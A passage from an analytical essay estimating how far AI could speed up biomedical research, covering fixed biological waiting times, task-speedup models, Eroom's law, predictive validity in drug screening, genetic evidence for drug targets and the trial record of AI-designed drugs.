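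Waiting times in mouse research add up quickly. Combining two altered genes from different strains takes at least two generations, and only about one in 16 of the second generation inherits both alterations from both parents. Blekhman describes colonies that take many months to breed and disease models that give a first meaningful result only once the animals have aged.

Some of these waits depend on the organism researchers choose. A discussion at Asimov Press compares *E. coli*, whose colonies take at least 14 hours to appear on a plate, with *Vibrio natriegens*, whose colonies can appear in six. Copying a piece of DNA in bacteria takes several days partly because the cells have to grow overnight. One participant guesses that a faster organism would save a month or two over a PhD.

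Waiting time has fallen further in laboratory evolution, in which researchers repeatedly let a molecule mutate and keep the best versions. Harvard Magazine's *Harnessing Evolution* (2016) reports that one round used to take about a week, so a thousand rounds would have taken about two decades. In 2011 the chemist David Liu's laboratory developed PACE, which uses a virus that replicates extremely fast to run a thousand rounds in six weeks. The rounds still run one after another, but each is more than a hundred times shorter.

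The waiting time is therefore fixed only for a given method and question. A researcher who wants to evolve a protein can shorten it by switching to a faster-growing host, but one who wants to know what a drug does to an old mouse can't switch to another species without changing the question.

### A three-year project in 3.6 months

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, used the time formula to estimate how far AI could shorten a biomedical project. They divided research into nine tasks:

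- reviewing existing knowledge
- generating ideas and hypotheses
- designing experiments
- obtaining ethical approval and permits
- carrying out experiments
- analysing data
- interpreting results
- writing the manuscript
- getting it published

They classed carrying out experiments as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

Next they searched publications up to March 2025 for measurements of how much AI or automation speeds up such tasks. They extracted 20 speedup factors from 16 publications. Most fell into two clusters, one below 3 and the other above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. They took a factor of 2 from the low cluster as a realistic gain from current systems for both kinds of work. To represent a future AI that runs robotic laboratories with little supervision, they took factors of 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work from the high cluster.

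Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Of the physical months, 3 are spent waiting for biological processes and cannot be shortened. With the future speedup factors, the cognitive work shrinks to about a week and the other 9 months of physical work to about 11 days. The project then takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and the share of it spent waiting for biology rises from 8 percent to 83 percent.

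Much of that tenfold gain comes from robots. In the model, speeding up only the cognitive work shortens the project to 12.2 months, a roughly threefold gain. *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), MedUni Vienna's summary of the work, describes compressible tasks as mainly information processing, which could easily lead a reader to credit the whole tenfold gain to faster thinking.

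The result depends heavily on the assumption that 3 of the 12 physical months are fixed by biology. The table varies that number and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Fixed months | Gain with current factors | Length with future factors | Gain with future factors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 months | 21 | 36 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.6 months | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 6.5 months | 5.6 | 6 |
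| 9 | 1.6 | 9.4 months | 3.8 | 4 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 12.2 months | 2.9 | 3 |

With 9 fixed months instead of 3, the gain falls from 10 to 3.8. The factor for cognitive work matters much less, since raising it from 100 to 1,000 would save less than a week in any row. With current factors, the number of fixed months makes little difference (the gain stays between 1.5 and 1.9), so we will not learn from experience with today's tools which row a project belongs in.

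No single row fits all of biomedicine. A project that tests compounds on cells might have one month of fixed time, while a study of ageing mice might have more than twelve. Hebenstreit and colleagues also left out changes that would reduce the number of experiments or replace them with simulation. They consider such changes possible but hard to quantify, so their tenfold estimate applies to research done roughly as it is today.

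### From faster tasks to faster projects

The factors of 100 and 25 come from measurements on particular tasks, often under favourable conditions. In the supplementary tables of their 2025 preprint, Hebenstreit and colleagues list 8 figures for cognitive work and 12 for physical work. Five of the cognitive figures lie between 1.3 and 3, and three of those five come from consulting, professional writing and programming. The other three are above 100, and all of them describe work done entirely on a computer:

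- One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that human editors said takes 10 to 40 hours.
- Another found which genes differ in activity between samples in 5 minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours.
- A third completed a whole cycle of computational research in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks.

The speed-up in the last comparison is 150 to 300 if the human weeks include nights and weekends, and 35 to 70 if they are 40-hour weeks. Calendar time is the right measure of how soon a project finishes, but part of this gain comes from the machine running outside working hours.

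Two of the sources let us compare the speed of a task with that of a whole project. Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers, reports from its own data that it produces publishable results 90 times faster, in a day instead of three months, and that the time to publication halves, from 1.96 years to one. Faster data could account for that entire saving only if a project needed about four of those three-month rounds. In the second source, a project using a robotic system for protein engineering took six months, including shipping delays, instead of 6 to 12. The system's developers estimated that the project could take one or two weeks if the system ran continuously. Hebenstreit and colleagues count the measured 1- to 2-fold speedup and the hypothetical 15- to 50-fold speedup as separate figures among their 20.

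Several of the physical figures also measure how much work a machine completes in a given time, rather than how quickly it finishes one experiment. A robot chemist did 688 experiments in 8 days, handling 16 samples at a time. A person needs about half a day for each experiment, so the speed-up is around 40. But 688 experiments make 43 batches of 16, and if the batches ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, so a single result came little sooner than it would have from a person. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that robots gain mainly from parallel and continuous operation, yet in their formula they treat the factor of 25 as a cut in duration. This overstates the time saved in a project whose experiments depend on each other, though it is fair if they can all run together.

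The evidence therefore supports very large gains on some tasks and, so far, about a doubling for whole projects. A tenfold gain for a whole project would require the best results on single tasks to spread to nearly everything else. That scenario isn't unreasonable, because the search ended in March 2025, AI has improved a great deal since then, and the table shows that a cognitive factor well below 100 would give most of the gain. Its weak points are the factor for physical work and the number of fixed months.

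### What eight researchers expected

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight researchers who had led projects published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. These projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the model project, and cognitive tasks took up 73 percent of the time. Carrying out the experiments took between 6 and 36 months.

The researchers then judged whether factors of 100 and 25 were plausible for their own projects. All seven who answered for experimental design thought the factor too high, as did seven of eight for both generating hypotheses and carrying out experiments. More found it plausible for ethical approval (four of seven), writing the manuscript (four of eight) and publication (three of eight).

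They also rated 12 possible limits on faster research. They ranked the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools and findings highest, with two calling it a moderate limit, four a major one and two a crucial one. They disagreed about biological time, which three called crucial and one called insignificant. We would expect this disagreement if projects differ in how much waiting they involve. One researcher explained that drawing blood from 200 people takes a definite amount of time, and another that the study had to measure an effect three months after treatment.

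Eight people are too few to represent biomedical research, and Hebenstreit and colleagues describe the survey as exploratory. The timelines still show why sceptics and optimists can start from the same projects and reach different estimates of the maximum speed-up. Reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses took up about 9 percent of the researchers' time, close to Blekhman's 5 percent. If AI made only those tasks instantaneous, the average project would speed up by a factor of 1.1. If AI made all eight cognitive tasks instantaneous and left the experiments as they were, the factor would be 3.6, or 2.2 if the wait for publication also stayed the same.

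Some delays in research come from institutions rather than from thinking or biology. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one estimate that peer review takes 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Ethical approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Faster analysis won't shorten these delays unless journals and committees change how they work. The delay to publication may matter less than it appears to, since other scientists can build on a preprint months before a journal accepts it.

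A start-up called Capable has shown how much of this waiting an organisation can remove. The company says its laboratory, which Blekhman describes, can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Capable built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory and not from the AI. That seems right, but it also weakens the sceptical case, because much of what looked like a physical limit turned out to be queues, shipping and permissions. A 24-hour cycle can still include only effects that appear within 24 hours.

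### Finishing sooner and finishing more

Amdahl's rule assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues made three programs run more than a thousand times faster on 1,024 processors, even though 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200 for those shares. They exceeded it because they enlarged the simulations to suit the machine, and the sequential part barely grew.

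Biologists can grow many cultures at once, and ten thousand take no longer than one if there is room for them. A fixed wait therefore sets a minimum on how long one project takes (latency) without limiting how many projects finish per year (throughput).

A theorem about queues connects the two. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains it with a supermarket. The average number of customers in the shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. If 120 customers arrive per hour and each stays half an hour, the shop contains 60 on average. For a research institute where the number of projects stays steady, this means

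Projects finished per year = projects under way ÷ length of a project in years

An institute with 12 three-year projects under way finishes 4 a year. It could finish 40 a year by shortening each project to 3.6 months or by running 120 three-year projects at once. Running more projects would not make any of them finish sooner, and the institute would need ten times as many staff, benches and animals.

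The law also applies to the laboratory stage alone. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' example, each project spends 12 of its 36 months on physical work, so on average 4 of the institute's 12 projects are in the laboratory at any time. Suppose the laboratory has room for exactly 4 projects, and each keeps its place until its experiments end.

If AI speeds up only the cognitive work, a project takes about a year instead of three, but it still occupies the laboratory for 12 months, so the institute still finishes 4 projects a year. If robots also shorten the physical work, as in the tenfold scenario, each project occupies its place for 3.4 months and the institute finishes about 14 a year. To finish 40 a year, it would need 11 places. If 9 of the 12 laboratory months could not be shortened, the same 4 places would yield only about 5 projects a year.

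Either latency or throughput can therefore improve tenfold without changing the other. A person with a fast-moving disease cares mainly about latency, while the number of new treatments each year depends mainly on throughput.

### Experiments that wait for one another

Experiments can run at the same time only if nobody needs the result of one to plan another. If a line of research needs ten experiments in sequence, each with a fixed wait of 3 months, it will take at least 30 months. A thousand laboratories could complete a thousand such lines in that time, but they could not complete any one of them sooner by working together.

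They could try to run later experiments in advance. If each experiment has four possible results, and each result calls for a different next step, doing two rounds at once requires 5 experiments instead of 2. Doing three rounds at once requires 21, and doing all ten requires about 350,000. This is possible only if the later experiments don't need something physical that the earlier ones produce, such as a new strain of mice.

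Intelligence can make this possible with far fewer experiments, because a good scientist does not have to prepare for every result. The laboratory can guess how the current experiment will turn out and start the next one immediately, then guess that result too, and so on. When a guess is wrong, the laboratory discards the experiments that depended on it. If each guess is right with probability p, the laboratory completes on average 1/(1 − p) useful rounds in the time of one. The pace doubles if guesses are right half the time, and increases tenfold if they are right nine times out of ten. Having to run experiments in sequence therefore limits progress most where results are hard to predict, which is often the case for the experiments most worth doing.

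Better methods can also remove steps from the sequence. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* gives the example of DNA assembly, where one-step methods have replaced multi-step ones over the past 15 years. A researcher who assembles DNA every week saves time in every round of every project.

### A century of progress in ten years, or in one

Amodei predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up that depends on both latency and throughput. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new method for measuring or altering living things, and he expects the speed-up to come from making more of these discoveries. He is very sceptical about a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take a certain amount of time and scientists have to repeat them a minimum number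 of times, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

A century of progress in one year and a millennium of progress in ten both mean a hundred times today's pace, but more experiments can follow one another in ten years than in one.

The three-year project allows a rough check, since a century has room for 33 such projects in a row. In the least favourable case, all the progress of a century depends on one sequence of 33 projects, none of which can start before the last one ends. If biology fixes only 3 months of each project, each takes 3.6 months and the sequence takes ten years, so Amodei's main prediction is possible even in this extreme case. If biology fixes 9 months, the sequence takes about 26 years, and a decade is enough only if the longest sequence behind a century of progress contains no more than 12 projects.

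A year has time for three consecutive projects at 3.6 months each, or one at 9.4 months. A century of progress could fit into that year only if almost none of it depended on anything else discovered during that century. That is very hard to believe of a science in which each new tool makes the next one possible, so Amodei's scepticism seems right. A thousand years of progress in ten would also need a hundredfold rise in throughput, but it would allow sequences of up to 33 projects. It would still require enormous laboratory capacity and a great many discoveries that do not depend on one another.

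Nobody seems to have measured how long these sequences are. Amodei believes that many major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, and that scientists could often have made them years earlier. His main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool, which suggests that people missed a connection a more capable mind might have made. However, biologists spent part of that time finding out what the system does, and experiments did not show until 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses. That part required a sequence of experiments, so greater intelligence would have shortened it less than the rest.

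The check also leaves out testing in people. Amodei allows about a year to develop a drug that works extremely well, compared with the seven to ten years that clinical development usually takes. Even at one year per drug, researchers could make several attempts in a decade, learning from earlier failures, but only one in a year.

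## Choosing better drug candidates, and what that saves

A drug that fails in trials uses up patients and years just as a successful one does. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that only about 10 percent of clinical programmes end in approval. A scientist who could recognise the failures in advance would therefore get many more medicines from the same number of patients, so intelligence would partly substitute for patients. Researchers have gained far better tools for finding drug candidates since 1950, but the effect on the cost of new drugs has been discouraging.

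### Cheaper tools and more expensive drugs

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the improvements. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

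New drugs became much more expensive to develop over the same period. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved by the FDA per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over 60 years, that is a hundredfold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending kept growing.

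Sceptics can reasonably read this as evidence of a bottleneck, since output per dollar fell even though some inputs improved enormously. But most of these tools gave researchers more candidates and more data rather than better judgement about them, so Eroom's law is more direct evidence about cheap screening than about cognition. It also doesn't show that the tools were useless, because drugs might have become even more expensive to develop without them.

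The measure has problems. The OECD essay *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* points out that an FDA approval today means something different from one in the 1960s. Counting approvals also gives a vaccine for billions of people the same weight as a drug with a marginal benefit.

### Why costs rose

Scannell and his colleagues offered four explanations in 2012. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell says they are still broadly correct for 1950 to 2010.

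- New drugs have to compete with old ones that are cheap and work well. Generic drugs, the inexpensive copies that appear when patents expire, made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 percent today. Companies therefore move to diseases that have defeated researchers so far.
- Regulators have asked for more evidence since the thalidomide disaster, and they rarely relax a requirement. Scannell now thinks "cautious regulator" was an unfair name for this, because regulators reflect what society expects.
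- Companies responded to problems by adding money and people, which they could afford because returns were very good until about 2000.
- Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the chance that a drug will work in people.

Others put most of the blame on the price of trials. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, quotes a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who recalls that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and says it can now cost as much as $500,000. This is one executive's comparison and ignores inflation, but it fits the argument about complementary inputs. If discovery gets cheaper while trials cost more per patient, trials account for a growing share of a drug's cost.

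How much AI could help depends on what caused most of the hundredfold fall. If the main causes were the quality of older drugs and the public's limited tolerance of risk, which better thinking can't change, AI that chooses candidates well will recover only a small part of the fall. If the main cause was overconfidence in mass screening, better judgement could recover a great deal of it. Nobody seems to have worked out how much each cause contributed.

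Scannell and Bosley object to another common explanation for falling productivity, that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit." They argue that this is often circular, because the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is the fall in productivity it is supposed to explain. They also think people underestimate how difficult the early discoveries were.

### The trend since 2010

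Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, the FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year from 2000 to 2010, 34 a year from 2011 to 2017, and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, followed by 46 in 2025. Spending also rose. The OECD essay describes a modest rise in approvals per dollar, while Scannell told Lubroth that the figure has stayed roughly flat. Either way, approvals per dollar have not made up their earlier losses.

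The OECD essay attributes part of the improvement to drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which researchers can now find the right patients and build good laboratory models. It also reports that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen, so approvals have risen faster than the number of people they could help.

The health-data company IQVIA found that clinical development took longer in 2025, reversing the improvement of recent years. Trials lasted longer overall, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026). AI might shorten these gaps, since they include planning and decisions as well as waiting, but it had not done so for the industry as a whole by 2025.

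Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator*, question whether productivity in medical research has fallen. The usual argument for a decline is that research effort keeps growing while health improves at a steady pace. They trained a language model to find publications that report trials of medicines in people, and it identified about 150,000 from 2010 to 2022. The number per year was essentially constant, and so was their quality, as far as citations and similar measures can show. Earlier economists had found a rising number of trials because their keyword searches also picked up reviews and other papers that only discuss trials.

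This removes much of the support for a decline since 2010, including the version that Kording and Marinescu used as evidence that intelligence has saturated. It doesn't refute Eroom's law, because the data begin just after the long fall in approvals per dollar ended. Durvasula and colleagues also count trials, not their cost. If companies ran the same number of trials each year but each trial cost more, productivity would look stable on their measure and fall on Scannell's.

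### Why a slightly better model is worth so much

Researchers can't test a million compounds in people, so they first test them on substitutes such as a protein in a dish or a sick mouse. A substitute's predictive validity is how closely its results track those in patients. Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model of drug selection to find out how much predictive validity matters.

In the simplest version, each candidate has a true value, which is how well it would do in patients, and a score in the laboratory model. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, represents predictive validity. If ρ is 1, ranking candidates by score puts them in the same order as ranking them by true value, and if ρ is 0, it is no better than ranking them at random.

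A candidate is good if its true value is above some high bar. Researchers see only the scores, so they send forward the candidates whose scores are above a threshold. The more candidates they can screen, the higher they can set the threshold. For instance, a laboratory that needs ten candidates can take the best 1 in 1,000 if it screens 10,000, and the best 1 in 10,000 if it screens 100,000. The quality of the selection is

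Share of chosen candidates that are good = P(high score and high true value) ÷ P(high score)

where P stands for probability. The table applies this formula to a collection in which 1 percent of the candidates are good.

| Correlation with patients (ρ) | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
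| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

With a very poor model, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the share of good ones only from 2.3 to 3.0 percent, while raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles that share. The top scorers on a poor test mostly have some quality that raises their scores without helping patients, so a bigger search finds candidates with more of that quality. At ρ = 0.4, raising ρ by 0.1 helps slightly more than screening ten times as many candidates, but less than screening a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley found that a rise of 0.1 helped more than a tenfold increase in screening over much of the range they examined. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

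Screening more candidates becomes valuable once the model predicts well. At a predictive validity of ρ = 0.6, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the share of good ones from 35 to 67 percent. Predictive validity and the number of candidates are therefore complementary inputs, so an AI that designs millions of molecules is most useful to a laboratory that already has a good way to test them.

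Real laboratories use several tests in a row. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. Researchers using one test with a correlation of 0.9 would screen 14 candidates for each good one they find. They would screen 33 using two tests with correlations of 0.7, and 70 using three with correlations of 0.6. A second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but predicts results in patients poorly. AI trained on mouse experiments carries this risk, because it could become very good at predicting results in mice without adding any information about people.

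Scannell and Bosley use their model to explain Eroom's law. Some laboratory models, such as infected animals for antibiotics and animals with high blood pressure for drugs that lower it, had high predictive validity. These models led to good drugs, the drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost their reason to keep using the models. Research moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the models are poor but researchers still use them because nobody has anything better. A small fall in average predictive validity could then cancel out huge gains in screening.

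The mathematics shows only that this could have happened. Scannell and Bosley did not measure predictive validity over time, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure it precisely, because that would require testing many drug candidates in both the model and people.

Greater intelligence could raise predictive validity without new experiments by helping researchers decide which existing models to trust. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often already know which models these are, but give that knowledge too little weight compared with cost, speed and fashion. Greater intelligence could also help researchers combine models that fail for different reasons, so that their errors partly cancel. Scannell told Lubroth that he co-founded his company after seeing its compounds work in 12 blinded studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs with very different injuries. The statistical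 reasoning for combining models is sound, though Scannell has a stake in the compounds and they still have to work in patients.

The main objection is that AI needs good data to learn from. The OECD essay argues that models too poor to identify good drugs will also produce poor training data, and that better biological data are expensive and slow to collect. Companies have little reason to pay for them, because a competitor can copy a successful target as soon as early trial results appear. Even an AI that reasons well about weak evidence can't extract information about patients that the evidence doesn't contain.

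### How many patients perfect selection would save

If 10 percent of the candidates that enter trials succeed, perfect selection would give at most ten times as many approvals per candidate. The possible gain is larger where fewer candidates succeed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the chance that a cancer drug gets through all three phases at less than 5 percent, which would allow a gain of more than twentyfold.

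However, patients are scarcer than candidates, and the saving in patients is much smaller because most drugs that fail do so before the largest trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes the FDA's estimates that about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase I and about 33 percent from Phase II. If 100 drugs enter trials and 10 are approved, about 23 enter Phase III and 43 percent of those succeed. The table combines these rates with trial sizes within the FDA's ranges.

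| Phase | People per drug | Drugs tested for 10 approvals today | People today | People with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 600 |
| II | 300 | 70 | 21,000 | 3,000 |
| III | 3,000 | 23 | 69,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 3,360 | | 96,000 | 33,600 |

Perfect selection would cut the number of participants needed per approved drug by 90 percent in Phase I but by only a little over half in Phase III, which enrolls most of the participants. The same number of patients would therefore yield 2.9 times as many approvals, rather than ten times. If Phase III needed only 300 people per drug, the gain would be about fivefold. Using the FDA's estimate of a 25 to 30 percent success rate in Phase III, instead of the 43 percent used here, would give a gain of about 4.5 times. A reasonable ceiling for better selection alone is therefore three to five times as many approvals from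 a fixed number of patients.

The saving also depends on which failures better selection prevents. These changes all start from the example in the table:

- If 90 percent of drugs passed Phase I instead of 70 percent, approvals per candidate would rise by 29 percent, but the number of people needed per approval would fall by only 1 percent.
- If the success rate in Phase II doubled, approvals per candidate would double and people per approval would fall by 14 percent.
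- If the success rate in Phase III doubled, approvals per candidate would again double, and people per approval would fall by half.

A drug that passes Phase I and fails later is tested on more patients than one that fails in Phase I. Companies that advertise a high Phase I success rate may therefore have done very little to reduce the number of patients needed for trials, unless their drugs also do better in later phases.

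The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which the work before human trials accounts for only 7 percent of direct spending on a new drug, compared with about 68 percent for Phases I to III. Most of the rest goes on studies after approval. Making discovery free would save at most that 7 percent, while making it more accurate could also save part of the spending on trials. For small biotech companies, which often sell their drugs after Phase II, the essay puts the early work at about 30 percent of spending. These potential savings are a good reason to invest in better discovery, but they do not change how many patients are needed to test a new drug.

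These calculations assume that enough good candidates exist to fill the trials, and that every drug still goes through all three phases. Better selection does not by itself make a trial short, because researchers still have to follow patients until the drug's effect appears.

AI could also increase the number of patients needed per approval. If it makes molecules cheaper without making predictions better, companies may send more weak candidates into trials. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and the OECD essay says that nearly everyone involved considered the laboratory models behind them inadequate. One executive quoted in The Century of Biology offered a promising drug to a pharmaceutical company and learned that the company already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

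### Targets with genetic support

Human genetics is one of the few ways to learn about patients without running a trial. People inherit different versions of their genes, and some versions make a particular protein weaker or more active. If people with a weaker version of a protein are less likely to develop a disease, a drug that blocks the protein might prevent or treat it. Because this evidence comes from humans, it doesn't depend on results in mice carrying over to patients.

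Minikel and colleagues tested how well this works on 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, taken from development programmes added since 2000. Only 7.3 percent of the pairs had genetic evidence linking the target to the disease or to a very similar trait. Programmes with this evidence were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from Phase I to launch. They were 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from a catalogue of mostly rare diseases caused by single genes, where researchers can be more confident that they have the right gene.

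In most areas of medicine, genetic support made the most difference in Phases II and III, which mainly test whether a drug works. Higher success rates in these phases also do the most to reduce the number of trial participants needed per approval. About 5 percent of programmes now in trials have genetic support. If the average success rate is 10 percent, the rate is roughly 9 percent without support and 24 percent with it. If every drug had the 24 percent rate, and the gain fell equally on Phases II and III, the number of trial participants per approval in the example above would drop by about 40 percent.

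A second kind of evidence, as informative as the genetic evidence and independent of it, would raise the success rate from 24 percent to about 50 percent, and a third would raise it to about 75 percent. The second would add more to the success rate than the first did, so the returns from better prediction do not diminish until success is fairly common. It is uncertain whether AI can find such evidence, because much of the other evidence about a target comes from the same few experiments and is not independent.

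Minikel and colleagues estimate that clinical programmes have explored only 1.1 percent of the gene-disease links that genetic evidence supports. Programmes that started from a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial. Some of that time surely went to laboratory work, but some passed before anyone noticed the opportunity or decided to pursue it. AI could plausibly shorten this second part considerably.

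There are good reasons to doubt that switching to these targets would produce a 2.6-fold gain. Researchers found most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, which makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because companies were not putting more effort into targets they knew had support. But it remains unclear how much a company would gain by choosing targets for their genetic support in advance, a limitation that *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* describes in earlier studies with the same design. The supported targets that companies have already tried may also be the easiest to reach with a drug.

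Diabetes shows how rarely a genetic link becomes a medicine. Two large studies raised the number of genes associated with type 2 diabetes from 217 to 862. The 645 new genes included the targets of only two marketed drugs. Of 19 genes with strong effects in rare inherited forms of diabetes, four were targets of marketed drugs. Genetics can produce a much better list of targets than average and still leave hundreds to test.

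The expected financial savings are also modest. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* cites a prediction that the direct cost per launched drug would fall by 22 percent, give or take 13, if the share of drugs with genetic support rose from 15 to 50 percent. The prediction is based on an earlier estimate that genetic support doubles the success rate. This saving would be valuable but tiny compared with the hundredfold increase in costs since 1950.

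### The clinical record of AI-designed drugs

AI-designed drugs provide a more direct test, because companies have been putting them into trials for about a decade. A widely cited 2024 analysis counted 75 that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, 80 to 90 percent of those that finished Phase I succeeded, well above the industry average. In Phase II the success rate was about 40 percent, similar to that of other drugs.

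We would expect this pattern if AI had become good at chemistry but not at biology. Phase I results depend largely on how well the body tolerates, absorbs and removes a drug, which is mostly determined by the molecule's design. But even a perfectly designed molecule will fail in Phase II if its target has little to do with the disease.

Even the success in Phase I may be partly due to easy targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If other companies have already shown that a target is safe to act on, a new drug for it is more likely than the average drug to prove safe, whether or not AI helped design it.

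Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, addresses part of this problem by comparing AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. In the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than the others. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had completed Phase III to analyse. IQVIA checked that each programme really used AI, which makes the figures more trustworthy but the sample smaller. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, so the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of better design from that of easier biology.

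The equal rates in Phase II suggest that AI-enabled programmes produce more working drugs per candidate. If their drugs had passed Phase I only because the companies were less strict, more of them should have failed in Phase II. But as the earlier calculation showed, fewer failures in Phase I save very few patients. Success rates for the industry as a whole did not change.

Rentosertib is a more demanding test, because AI helped choose both its target and its molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. In a Phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging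 for a new target, but the trial was mainly designed to test safety, the groups were very small, and the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlapped. A larger and longer trial could easily show a smaller benefit or none.

The drug closest to approval, Takeda's zasocitinib, has much stronger evidence behind it but is based on a less novel idea. It treats psoriasis by blocking an enzyme, TYK2. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it beat an existing drug aimed at the same enzyme. An FDA decision is due in early 2027. Patients benefit from a better drug whether or not its target is new, so this is a success for molecular design. But it is little evidence that AI can pick the right target for a disease nobody yet knows how to treat.

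People also disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and that there is no agreed standard for the label. Zasocitinib is likely to succeed, and so few AI drugs have advanced this far that including it could noticeably change their success rate.

According to the same tracker, one AI candidate's developer also dropped it in Phase I, another candidate failed in Phase IIa, and no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI, because even a successful drug that entered trials in 2020 would reach the market between 2027 and 2030 if it took the usual seven to ten years.

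The Phase II success rates are also too uncertain to be strong evidence about whether AI helps. If ten drugs finish Phase II and four succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, which is consistent with no improvement or a very large one. If AI had raised the rate from 40 to 60 percent, researchers would need results from about 50 drugs to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, and they would still have to check that those drugs did not have unusually easy targets.

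## Patients and follow-up: how large and how long a trial has to be

The estimate that better selection could yield three to five times as many approvals from the same patients assumed that trials stay the same size. If AI also makes drugs work better, trials can be smaller, because a larger benefit can be detected in fewer patients. Amodei and Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who campaigns for faster clinical trials, disagree about how much time this would save.

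### What Amodei and Teslo disagree about

Amodei attributes much of the delay to the drugs themselves, though he thinks bureaucracy also slows trials down. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge study to find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says AI will probably produce safer drugs with larger effects. Trials could then be smaller and cheaper even if regulators changed nothing.

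In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo objects that a drug's probability of success and the speed of its trial are separate variables. Greater confidence in a drug doesn't shorten the time hospitals take to recruit patients or the time side effects take to appear.

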